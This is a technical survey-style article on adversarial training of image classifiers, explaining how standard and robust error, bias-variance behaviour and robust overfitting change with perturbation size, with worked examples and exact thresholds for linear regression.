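# How Generalization Error Changes with Perturbation Size in Adversarial Training: Phase Transitions and Robust Overfitting

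## Adversarial training and the errors used to judge it

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change its answer. During training, an attack algorithm searches for the small change to each training image that raises the model's loss most, and the model then learns from the altered images. The experimenter sets a limit on the size of these changes, called the perturbation size and written ε. When ε = 0, the method is the same as ordinary training on unaltered images, which is called clean training. As ε increases, the training set gets harder to fit and accuracy on unaltered images usually falls. Several theories also predict an abrupt change as ε increases.

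Adversarial training responds to a discovery reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), that a perturbation too faint to see could change a trained network's prediction on a test image. The paper called the altered inputs "adversarial examples". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who moves every pixel value by ε, each in the direction that pushes the sum towards the wrong answer, shifts the sum by ε times the total of the absolute weights. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, so if the weights average 0.01 in size and each number moves by 3% of its range, the sum moves by more than 0.9. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Their logistic regression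 model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% when the attacker could move each pixel by a quarter of its range.

### Norm balls, and what 8/255 means

A norm measures the size of a perturbation δ, a list of pixel changes, as a single number. Nearly all the work on this subject uses the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The norm ball of radius ε around an image x is the set of all images x + δ with the norm of δ at most ε. The attack may pick any image in this ball.

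Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. When these values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one step is 1/255. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attack change every colour value in the image at once, each by up to 8 steps. A value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. Attacks also clip values to the valid range, as the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, so a value of 3 can end only between 0 and 11.

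A value of ε means little without its norm. An ℓ2 limit applies to the combined change across all the colour values in an image. With ε = 0.5, the attack can change one colour value by half its range, or change all 3,072 values by about 2.3/255 each. Changing every value in the same image by 8/255, the most an ℓ∞ limit of that size allows, gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

Perturbation size also has a natural upper limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an adversary who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, which defeats every classifier. Researchers usually use far smaller perturbations. RobustBench, a leaderboard for robust models, limits perturbations to 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and to 4/255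 in ℓ∞ for the larger images of ImageNet.

### The objective and the attack

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimization wrapped around a maximization. For n training images x_i with labels y_i, a model f with parameters θ and a loss ℓ, the training problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le \varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

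In the inner maximization, the attacker chooses the allowed perturbation that maximizes the loss for each image separately, given the current parameters. The trainer then adjusts the parameters to reduce this worst-case loss, which is the outer minimization.

For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training uses an approximation. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes one step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps. It begins at a random point inside the ball and, under an ℓ∞ limit, repeats the update

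$$\delta^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),y\big)\Big).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, moves every value by the step size α in that direction, and then clips any total change beyond ε. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale, with seven steps. Suppose the random start shifts a pixel value by +3 and the gradient there stays positive. The shift becomes 5, then 7, then 9, which is clipped to 8 and stays there for the remaining four steps. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attack moves along the gradient, scaled to length α, and shrinks δ to length ε whenever it grows longer than that. After the last step, the trainer computes the loss on the perturbed images and updates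 θ as usual.

Neither step of this procedure is fully guaranteed to work. PGD could miss the true maximum because a network's loss has many local maxima inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This suggests, but does not prove, that a single run usually gets close to the maximum. For the outer step, Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid descent direction, but the theorem assumes a smoothness that common networks lack. The better evidence for this step is that the adversarial training loss fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

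### Standard error, robust error and the gap

Standard error is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model gets wrong. Robust error counts an input as wrong if any point in its ball fools the model:

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,f(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{ for some }\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\,\big].$$

At ε = 0, robust test error equals standard test error. Robust training error is the same measure computed on the training set, and the robust generalization gap is robust test error minus robust training error. Many theoretical papers define the gap using the loss instead, because a loss is easier to differentiate and bound.

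A linear classifier shows all of these quantities without any need for PGD. Let the model predict the sign of w·x with w = (0.6, 0.8), a weight vector whose ℓ2 norm is 1. The margin of a point with label y = ±1 is y(w·x), positive when the model is right. The point x = (0.5, 0) with label +1 has margin 0.3. Among all perturbations of ℓ2 length ε, the most damaging one points straight against w and lowers the margin by ε times the weight norm:

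$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)=y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_2 = 0.3-\varepsilon .$$

At ε = 0.3 the perturbed point is (0.32, −0.24), which lies on the decision boundary, and the model misclassifies it for any larger ε. Doubling w would not change this threshold, because the margin and the penalty would both double. Under an ℓ∞ limit the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 1.4ε, so the threshold for the same point drops to about 0.21. Goodfellow and colleagues put this ℓ∞ penalty directly into the logistic loss, where it gives the exact worst-case loss. Linear regression also has an explicit worst-case loss.

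In this example, the classifier has five training points with margins 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and five test points with margins −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. We can find its errors under ℓ2 perturbations by counting the points it misclassifies.

| ε | Robust training error | Robust test error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 40% | 40 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% | 40 |
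| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

As the perturbation size grows, the gap between robust training error and robust test error widens, then vanishes when the classifier fails on every training and test example. A small gap therefore indicates low robust test error only when the robust training error is also small.

A network's measured robust error is always an estimate, and it tends to be too low because a weak attack misses some perturbations that would have worked. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network whose robust error at ε = 8/255 was 43.9% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 54.2% against twenty. Evaluations have since settled on AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench's ℓ∞ track average 12.5% standard error and 46.6% robust error under AutoAttack. The most robust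 model has 6.4% standard error and 24.7% robust error.

### Two radii and three different curves

Every robust error involves two choices of ε. The training radius is the ε in the training objective, and the evaluation radius is the ε of the attack at test time. Most experiments set them equal, and papers often use the same letter for both. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) uses separate symbols.

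In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained CIFAR-10 networks at several ℓ∞ radii and tested each at its own training radius. They also tested a network trained on clean images, which had a standard error of 7.8%.

| ε | Robust error at ε, clean training | Robust error at ε, trained at ε | Standard error, trained at ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 99.0% | 30.1% | 10.4% |
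| 4/255 | 99.9% | 42.2% | 13.5% |
| 8/255 | 100.0% | 58.1% | 20.4% |

Robust error can rise or fall as the training radius increases, depending on whether the evaluation radius changes too. When the evaluation radius is fixed at 8/255, increasing the training radius from 0 to 8/255 lowers robust error from 100% to 58.1%. When both radii increase together over the same range, robust error rises from 7.8% to the same 58.1%, since both comparisons end at the same network. This rise doesn't show that stronger adversarial training makes models less robust, because the perturbations used for evaluation also get larger.

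The matched curve rises partly because a larger perturbation ball contains every smaller one. A fixed model's robust error therefore cannot fall as the evaluation radius grows, and neither can the robust error of the best possible model at each radius. So a rising matched curve is not evidence that training has gone wrong. Isolating the effect of training requires a fixed evaluation radius, where robust error can rise or fall as the training radius grows. Clarysse and colleagues prove that it rises in one linear setting, with fewer samples than dimensions and an attack along the one informative feature. They explain that robust error is at most the standard error plus the chance that an attack flips the prediction, and in that setting a larger training radius raises the standard error faster than it lowers that chance.

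Researchers can also train one model and vary only the evaluation radius. Mądry and colleagues did this with a network trained at ε = 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and its accuracy dropped sharply just past 0.3. This is a real threshold in ε, but it applies to a single trained network and doesn't indicate what training at 0.35 would have produced.

### What "phase transition" can mean

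In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change of state, such as melting. Papers on adversarial training use the term for at least three different things.

In the most literal use of "phase transition", some quantity has a kink at a fixed ε for a given model and data distribution. In the small example above, the robust training error starts to rise from zero at exactly ε = 0.3. Tsipras and colleagues describe a related threshold for linear classifiers under an ℓ∞ attack. A feature is worth using only if its correlation with the label is at least roughly ε, so features drop out of the model as ε passes their correlations. The change is more gradual in trained networks. *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2021) swept the training radius and found that the variance of the model's predictions peaks near the radius where the network can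 no longer fit its perturbed training set.

Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, use "phase transition" to mean a change in asymptotic order, and say that it is unlike a melting point. In linear regression with d features, n samples and an ℓ2 attack, their critical attack strength ε* is of order √(d/n). Adversarial training becomes statistically indistinguishable from clean training if ε shrinks faster than that as n grows, and remains different if ε shrinks more slowly or not at all. With d = 100, √(d/n) is 0.1 for ten thousand samples and 0.01 for a million, but any constant multiple of those values would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem therefore can't determine whether ε = 0.08 is above or below the critical strength in a particular experiment.

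The term "phase transition" also describes successive stages of one training run. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, analyse a two-layer network on artificial images made of one informative patch and some noise. The network first learns part of the informative signal, then stops learning it, and finally memorizes the noise specific to each training image. They call this a three-stage phase transition. It happens over training time, with the perturbation size held constant.

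Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, gave the name "robust overfitting" to a rise in robust test error late in training while robust training error is still falling. They measure it as the robust test error of the final model minus that of the best checkpoint. Experimenters normally fix ε before training starts, so a threshold in ε cannot be the moment when overfitting begins. At most, crossing the threshold could change whether a run overfits or how early it does so. Showing either effect requires further argument, because robust overfitting is a change between checkpoints, while most theoretical bounds on robust error apply to a model at a single checkpoint, a limitation that Xu and Zhang (2024) criticize in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*. It remains open whether a threshold in ε, of either the fixed or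 the asymptotic kind, predicts whether or when robust overfitting begins.

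## How standard and robust error change with perturbation size in trained networks

A large network can learn to classify every perturbed training image correctly when the perturbation size ε is small, but not when ε is large enough. *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* contains the most detailed measurements of test error on either side of that point. In 2021, Yaodong Yu, Zitong Yang and three colleagues trained networks at many values of ε for the paper, to find out why standard error grows with ε even while a network fits its perturbed training images almost perfectly.

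Two common views of adversarial training lead to opposite predictions about how much a network depends on its particular training images. In one, adversarial training acts as regularization, a constraint that keeps the model simple, so the network should depend less on those images and miss more of the true pattern. In the other, the decision boundary has to wind around every perturbed training image and becomes jagged, so the network should depend more on those images.

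### Splitting test error into bias and variance

Yu and colleagues tested the two pictures by splitting the test error into two parts. Let f_T(x) be the list of class probabilities that a network trained on the set T assigns to a test image x, and let y be the correct answer in the same format, with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Write f̄(x) for the average of f_T(x) over many possible training sets. Then

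$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f_T(x)\|^2}_{\text{risk}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar f(x)\|^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f_T(x)-\bar f(x)\|^2}_{\text{variance}} .$$

Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of networks trained on infinitely many training sets. Variance is the extra error from using only one training set. The regularization picture predicts that as ε grows, bias rises and variance falls, while the jagged-boundary picture predicts that variance rises.

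Nobody has endlessly many training sets, but two are enough for an estimate. Yu and colleagues split the training set into two halves with no images in common and trained a network on each. The two networks' predictions are independent draws with the same mean, so the expected squared distance between them is exactly twice the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f_{T_1}(x)-f_{T_2}(x)\|^2 = 2\,\mathrm{Var}.$$

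Half the squared distance, averaged over the test images, therefore estimates the variance, and subtracting it from the risk leaves the bias. Suppose there are three classes, the right answer is (1, 0, 0), and the two networks output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The squared distance between the outputs is 0.08, so the variance estimate is 0.04. The networks' squared errors are 0.14 and 0.38, which average 0.26, so the bias estimate is 0.26 − 0.04 = 0.22.

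Because of the split, each network learned from only 25,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A smaller training set is easier to fit, so the networks probably reach the limit of what they can fit at a somewhat larger ε than they would with all the images.

### The sweep from 0 to 20/255

In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network 28 layers deep and ten times the basic width, on CIFAR-10 with ε from 0 to 20/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. They also trained smaller 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ten classes from ImageNet, with ε up to 16/255. Training lasted 200 epochs (passes through the training set), and the learning rate dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The training attack was PGD with ten steps of size ε/4. Ten such steps cover a distance of 2.5ε, which is enough to cross the ball of allowed perturbations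 at every ε.

On all three datasets, bias rose steadily with ε and made up most of the risk. Variance rose to a peak and then fell. The peak was near what Yu and colleagues call the robust interpolation threshold, the smallest ε at which robust training error exceeds 2%. They found the same pattern with ℓ2 attacks, and also when they decomposed cross-entropy loss instead of squared error.

Each of the two pictures therefore fits part of the variance curve, but neither predicts the change from rising to falling variance. Below the threshold, larger perturbations make the trained network more sensitive to which images it was trained on, as the jagged-boundary picture predicts. Above it, larger perturbations make networks trained on different halves of the data more alike, as regularization should.

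The size of the bias is the more surprising result. A model that fits its training set perfectly usually has low bias and high variance, but here bias is larger than variance even where robust training error is close to zero. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training imposes a strong implicit regularization, a preference for certain solutions that is not part of the objective, but they do not identify the preference.

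The robust interpolation threshold is a rather weak example of a phase transition in ε. The 2% cutoff is a convention for marking where robust training error rises above zero, and the variance peak is near that point, but there is no proof that the two must coincide. Bias is also larger than variance and is still rising when variance starts to fall, so the total may not fall with variance. Because these curves describe predictions on unperturbed test images, a variance peak in standard risk is not evidence of a peak in robust error.

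### A width sweep run backwards

The pattern resembles double descent, in which the test error of an ordinarily trained model rises to a peak as the model gets larger and then falls again. The peak occurs near the smallest model size that can fit the training set, and theorists have derived it exactly for some linear models. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that a network's variance also peaks there as its width grows. On this account, increasing ε is like decreasing width, because both make the training set harder to fit. Bias also rises in both cases.

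Yu and colleagues also varied network width under adversarial training, holding ε at 8/255 and changing the width factor from 1 to 20. Wider networks had lower variance, but past a certain width the bias barely improved. They suggest that variance depends on a general "effective model complexity", which increases with width and decreases with ε. The evidence so far is a resemblance between measured curves, and nobody has defined effective complexity well enough to calculate where the peak should fall for a given network.

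Stopping training early is a better check than the resemblance, because it changes how well the network fits without changing the images or the architecture. At epoch 100, the variance peak was at a smaller ε than at epoch 200, and so was the robust interpolation threshold. The peak's location therefore depends on how long the network has trained, and isn't tied to a fixed perturbation size at which images of different classes begin to overlap.

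For small ε, the networks stopped at epoch 100 also had lower risk on unperturbed images than the fully trained ones. All of that gain came from lower variance, as bias was slightly higher. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust accuracy also falls late in training, and that it falls more at 8/255 than at 2/255.

### Which simple models reproduce the pattern

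Yu and colleagues found the same four regularities on several datasets and used them to test simplified models of adversarial training. A model that produces the wrong variance curve must leave out something important.

The first experiment replaced the attack with random noise. In randomized smoothing, the trainer adds fresh Gaussian noise to each image every time it is used, without searching for a harmful direction. All four regularities still appeared as the noise grew. When the trainer instead added noise to each image once, before training, and kept it fixed, variance only rose as the noise grew. So the pattern requires perturbations that keep changing, but not an adversary. A likely reason is that fixed noise leaves just one version of each image to memorize, while fresh noise requires the network to be right on many versions, which it can no longer do once the noise is large enough.

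Yu and colleagues then tested the two-dimensional picture that many papers use to explain adversarial training, in which a boundary winds between small squares drawn around the training points. They drew 20 training points from the square [−1, 1]², labelled each by the sign of x₁ − x₂, left a strip around the diagonal empty, and trained a small network with ε from 0 to 0.5. The boundaries avoided nearly all the small squares but were very different for networks trained on different draws. Variance rose with ε across the whole range. In a 20-dimensional version with 200 points, variance rose and then fell, as it does on images. This rise and fall appeared in the versions they tried with ten or more dimensions, but not in those with five or fewer.

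They conclude that high dimension is essential and that the drawing is misleading. They may be right, but the same ε is a stronger attack in 20 dimensions than in the plane. A sum of coordinates (in the plane, a difference) divided by √d determines the label. Its typical size is about 0.58 in any dimension, but an ℓ∞ attack can shift it by ε√d. Moving a typical point across the true boundary therefore takes an ε of about 0.13 in 20 dimensions and about 0.41 in two. A sweep up to 0.5 goes far past that threshold in 20 dimensions but only just past it in the plane, so some of the contrast could come from the strength of the attack rather than from dimension itself.

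Logistic regression provides stronger evidence against the jagged-boundary explanation, because a linear classifier's boundary is flat. Its worst-case loss under an ℓ2 attack also has an exact formula, so the results don't depend on whether PGD found the worst perturbation. Yu and colleagues tested it on two artificial datasets with 100 dimensions. One had 100 training points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds. The other had 150 points, with one feature that matched the label 95% of the time and 99 features that were each weakly predictive. On both datasets, variance peaked at the robust interpolation threshold and bias dominated the error.

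Some linear classifier through the origin can fit all the perturbed points as long as ε is below the largest margin that a single weight vector of length 1 achieves on the whole training set. Robust training error must rise above zero at that margin, and it reaches the 2% that marks the threshold at or soon after that point.

Bias behaved slightly differently, dipping at small ε before it rose. Yu and colleagues attribute the dip to the simplicity of the data. A linear classifier is optimal for these distributions, so a little adversarial training does not push the boundary towards a qualitatively wrong shape, though it might on photographs.

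| Training and data | Bias rises steadily | Variance rises, then falls | Peak near the threshold | Bias dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, images | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Randomized smoothing, images | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fixed Gaussian noise, images | yes | no | no | yes |
| Adversarial training, boxes, 5 dimensions or fewer | yes | no | no | yes |
| Adversarial training, boxes, 10 dimensions or more | yes | yes | yes | yes |
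| Adversarial logistic regression | roughly | yes | yes | yes |

Passing this test is weak evidence for a model, since models with almost nothing in common pass it, but failing it is more informative. An explanation of the growing standard error that applies equally well to fixed noise, or to a few points on a plane, does not account for the fall in variance at large ε. The explanation also cannot rely on deep networks or curved boundaries, because logistic regression has neither.

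If bias makes up most of the error, methods that only reduce variance, such as early stopping, can help only to a limited extent. At ε = 8/255, Yu and colleagues found that adversarially pre-training the network on other data mainly lowered bias, while adding unlabelled images lowered both bias and variance. The same was true on perturbed test images.

### Training at a larger radius than the test

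The sweeps so far varied the training radius ε and tested on unperturbed images. Someone who needs robustness at 8/255 does not have to train at exactly that radius. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 at 1, 1.1 and 1.2 times 8/255 and attacked every network at 8/255. They did this once with CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 additional images whose labels came from a separate classifier.

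| Training radius | Standard error, CIFAR-10 only | Robust error at 8/255, CIFAR-10 only | Standard error, extra images | Robust error at 8/255, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 15.2% | 49.2% | 9.1% | 41.6% |
| 8.8/255 | 17.9% | 48.4% | 9.8% | 41.3% |
| 9.6/255 | 16.4% | 48.2% | 10.6% | 41.2% |

Without extra images, a 20% larger radius lowered robust error by 1.0 point. This is probably a real effect, because robust error varied by only about 0.23 points when Gowal and colleagues repeated the 8/255 baseline ten times. They picked the better of two runs for other settings, which favors the larger radii, but by much less than a point. With extra images, the gain was under 0.4 points and could easily be noise, since runs varied by 0.25 points. Standard error in the CIFAR-10-only column is also noisy. It varied by 1.2 points across the baseline runs, so the apparent improvement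 between 8.8/255 and 9.6/255 means little.

Even the larger gain can be achieved without increasing the radius. TRADES, a different training objective that penalizes any difference between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed versions of an image, reached 48.1% robust error when training at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues mention that TRADES did not benefit in the same way from larger radii, perhaps because it already trades standard accuracy for robustness.

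More recent results show a worse tradeoff from increasing the radius. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) tested a scheme that switches to a larger training radius, such as 10/255, after the first drop in the learning rate. For ReBAT, an existing training method, the switch lowered robust error under AutoAttack from 49.3% to 49.1% at the best checkpoint but raised standard error from 17.9% to 22.4%. For RPAT++, the paper's own method, the switch produced a similarly small robust gain and raised standard error by 3.4 points.

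A theorem in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives a reason to expect some benefit, since it implies that guaranteeing robustness on test data generally takes a larger perturbation budget in training than in testing. The accompanying experiment trained every network at 8/255 and attacked it at smaller radii, where the paper's method did better than its rivals. This supports the method, but it doesn't show how much larger the training radius should be, because the training radius never changed. These small gains also don't contradict Clarysse and colleagues' proof that a larger training radius can raise robust error, because CIFAR-10 photographs are very different from their linear setting.

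### Sweeps from 2025 and 2026

Networks have become much more robust at 8/255 since these measurements. The best CIFAR-10 network of Gowal and colleagues had 34.1% robust error under AutoAttack in 2020, and the most robust one in Bunzel's 2026 survey has 24.7%. The CIFAR-10 models in the survey still have lower standard accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, by an average of 7.6 points at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 3.5 points at 0.5 in ℓ2, which Bunzel describes as a weaker threat. Leaderboards measure robust error at a fixed ε, so only a sweep over ε can show whether the curve has kept its shape.

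*SORA* (2026) contains one such sweep on CIFAR-10, from 4/255 to 16/255. It compares methods that save time by using a single attack step in training. These include N-FGSM, which adds random noise before the step, and SORA, which adapts the step size. The robust errors below are for ten-step PGD at each network's training radius.

| ε | Standard error, N-FGSM | Robust error, N-FGSM | Standard error, SORA | Robust error, SORA |
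|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.6% | 33.6% | 12.2% | 33.1% |
| 8/255 | 21.0% | 51.3% | 20.1% | 51.4% |
| 12/255 | 30.6% | 62.5% | 27.8% | 62.7% |
| 16/255 | 38.8% | 70.8% | 32.3% | 72.9% |

Standard and robust error both rise with each increase in radius, without any jumps. The standard error at 4/255 and 8/255 is within about 1.5 percentage points of what Tsipras and colleagues measured in 2018.

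Robust error did jump for other methods in the same comparison. For MultiGrad, another single-step method, it rose from 63.4% at 12/255 to 100% at 16/255, while standard error fell slightly, from 26.5% to 25.1%. This is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a single-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports the same failure in a WideResNet-28-10 evaluated with AutoAttack. At 12/255, plain one-step training gave 19.8% standard error and 100% robust error, while the paper's own one-step method gave 28.9% and 67.9%. An unusually low standard error at a large ε can therefore be a sign that robust training has failed. The abrupt change with ε depends on the training attack, since other methods showed no such jump at the same radii.

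Evidence from other kinds of images is more limited but agrees. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), robust models trained at 8/255 consistently did slightly worse on test images than those trained at 4/255. *Concave Certificates* (2026) measured the gap between training and test accuracy on MNIST, using only 1,000 training images and ten runs at each ε. In many cases the gap followed a concave curve, meaning one whose slope never increases. Such a curve can bend sharply but cannot jump between its endpoints, so these runs don't support a sudden widening of the gap at some critical ε.

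The rise in standard error with ε has therefore held up, as has the rise in robust error when the training and test radii increase together. The variance peak has not been checked in the same way, because the newer sweeps measure error at each ε, not how much a network's predictions would change with a different training set. Variance is the smaller of the two terms that make up the error, so it could peak while total error still rises smoothly. The main evidence linking the variance peak to the robust interpolation threshold is still the 2021 experiments, in which each network was trained on half of the training data.

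## Exact error curves and thresholds in linear models

The worst attack on a linear model has an exact formula, which makes it possible to work out why a threshold lies where it does. Measurements on image networks show only roughly where error changes with ε. In one linear case, a few lines of algebra give the whole error curve, which has two thresholds at exact values of ε.

### The worst-case squared loss

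A linear regression model predicts a number y from an input x with the weighted sum θᵀx, and its residual is y − θᵀx. As with the linear classifier's margin, a perturbation δ of ℓ2 length at most ε can shift θᵀx by up to ε‖θ‖ either way. The attacker does most damage by moving the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong, so the residual grows in size by exactly ε‖θ‖:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\theta^\top(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-\theta^\top x|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|\big)^2 .$$

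*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) begins by deriving this formula. For example, suppose the right answer is 3, the model predicts 2.5, the weights have length 2 and ε = 0.1. The attack lowers the prediction to 2.3, which raises the squared loss from 0.25 to 0.49.

Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared residual plus two penalties on large weights. One is ε²‖θ‖², which has the same form as the penalty in ridge regression, a standard way to keep weights small. The other is 2ε|y − θᵀx|‖θ‖, which grows with both the residual and the weights.

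### A worked example with unlimited data

*Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) gives a closed-form solution for the noiseless case, where y = θ₀ᵀx, θ₀ has length 1, and the coordinates of x are independent standard Gaussians. The solution assumes unlimited training data, so the model minimizes the average loss over the whole distribution and there is no gap between training and test error.

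The average loss depends only on the length of θ and its distance from θ₀. Among all weight vectors of a given length, the nearest to θ₀ points the same way, so the best θ is cθ₀ for some c between 0 and 1. Its residual is (1 − c)θ₀ᵀx, which is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 − c. The mean absolute value of a standard Gaussian is k = √(2/π), about 0.80, and the robust risk (the mean squared error under attack) is therefore

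$$R(c)=(1-c)^2+2k\varepsilon\,c(1-c)+\varepsilon^2c^2 .$$

The standard risk is the term (1 − c)² alone. Half the derivative of R is −(1 − c) + kε(1 − 2c) + ε²c. At c = 1 this equals ε(ε − k), which is negative or zero as long as ε ≤ k, so there is no gain from making c smaller. At c = 0 it equals kε − 1, which is positive or zero once ε ≥ 1/k, so there is no gain from making c larger. R is convex, and these two checks settle the matter:

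$$c=\begin{cases}1 & \varepsilon\le k\approx0.80,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1-k\varepsilon}{1-2k\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2} & k<\varepsilon<1/k,\\[6pt] 0 & \varepsilon\ge 1/k\approx1.25.\end{cases}$$

| ε | c | Standard risk | Robust risk at ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.640 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.060 | 0.787 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.899 |
| 1.1 | 0.27 | 0.534 | 0.967 |
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.845 | 0.997 |
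| 1.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Up to ε ≈ 0.80, adversarial training returns exactly the same model as clean training, with the true weights θ₀. From about 1.25 on, the best model always predicts zero. The weights change from θ₀ to zero between these two thresholds, a range of about 0.46. At ε = 1, the best weights are half their true size and give a robust risk of about 0.90, only 10% lower than the risk of 1 from either keeping θ₀ or predicting zero.

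The cross term creates the lower threshold. If c drops from 1 by a small amount s, the ridge-like penalty falls by about 2ε²s. The squared residual rises by a negligible s², but the cross term rises by about 2kεs because it depends on the residual's absolute size. Shrinking the weights therefore lowers the sum of the three terms only if 2ε² exceeds 2kε, that is, if ε is above k.

Both thresholds are literal phase transitions in ε, but neither makes an error curve jump. The scale factor c has a corner at each threshold, while the slope of the robust risk is continuous at both. Standard risk rises gradually from zero at ε = 0.80 and has a visible corner only at ε = 1.25. Someone who measured only robust risk, even very precisely, would probably miss both transitions.

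### Label noise and unequal features

The lower threshold depends on the labels being perfect. If noise of variance σ² is added to each label, the residual has standard deviation √((1 − c)² + σ²), and a lemma of Javanmard and colleagues gives the risk as

$$R(c)=(1-c)^2+\sigma^2+2k\varepsilon\,c\sqrt{(1-c)^2+\sigma^2}+\varepsilon^2c^2 .$$

The slope at c = 1 is now 2kεσ + 2ε², which is positive for every ε above zero, so shrinking the weights slightly always lowers the adversarial risk. This is because the residuals already have a typical size of σ, which slight shrinking hardly changes, while the penalty on the weights falls immediately. For small ε the shrinkage is mild, with 1 − c about kεσ. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the weights shrink by about 8%, which adds only 0.007 to the standard risk.

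Noise also lowers the upper threshold. Half the slope at c = 0 becomes kε√(1 + σ²) − 1, so the zero model is optimal from

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\sqrt{\pi/2}}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}} ,$$

which is 0.89 for σ = 1. A result for finite datasets confirms this value. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove that zero weights minimize the adversarial loss exactly when ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where X holds the training inputs as rows and y the labels. With a fixed number of features and a growing number of samples n, ‖Xᵀy‖/n approaches 1 and ‖y‖₁/n approaches k√(1 + σ²), and their ratio is the threshold above.

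So with noisy labels and unlimited data, adversarial and clean training do not agree exactly over any range of ε. This is consistent with Xing, Song and Cheng's critical attack strength of order √(d/n), which shrinks to zero as n grows.

Real features also differ in how much they vary. For inputs with covariance matrix Σ and noiseless labels, Xing and colleagues found the thresholds

$$\varepsilon_1=\frac{k\,\|\theta_0\|}{\sqrt{\theta_0^\top\Sigma^{-1}\theta_0}},\qquad \varepsilon_2=\frac{\sqrt{\theta_0^\top\Sigma^{2}\theta_0}}{k\sqrt{\theta_0^\top\Sigma\,\theta_0}} .$$

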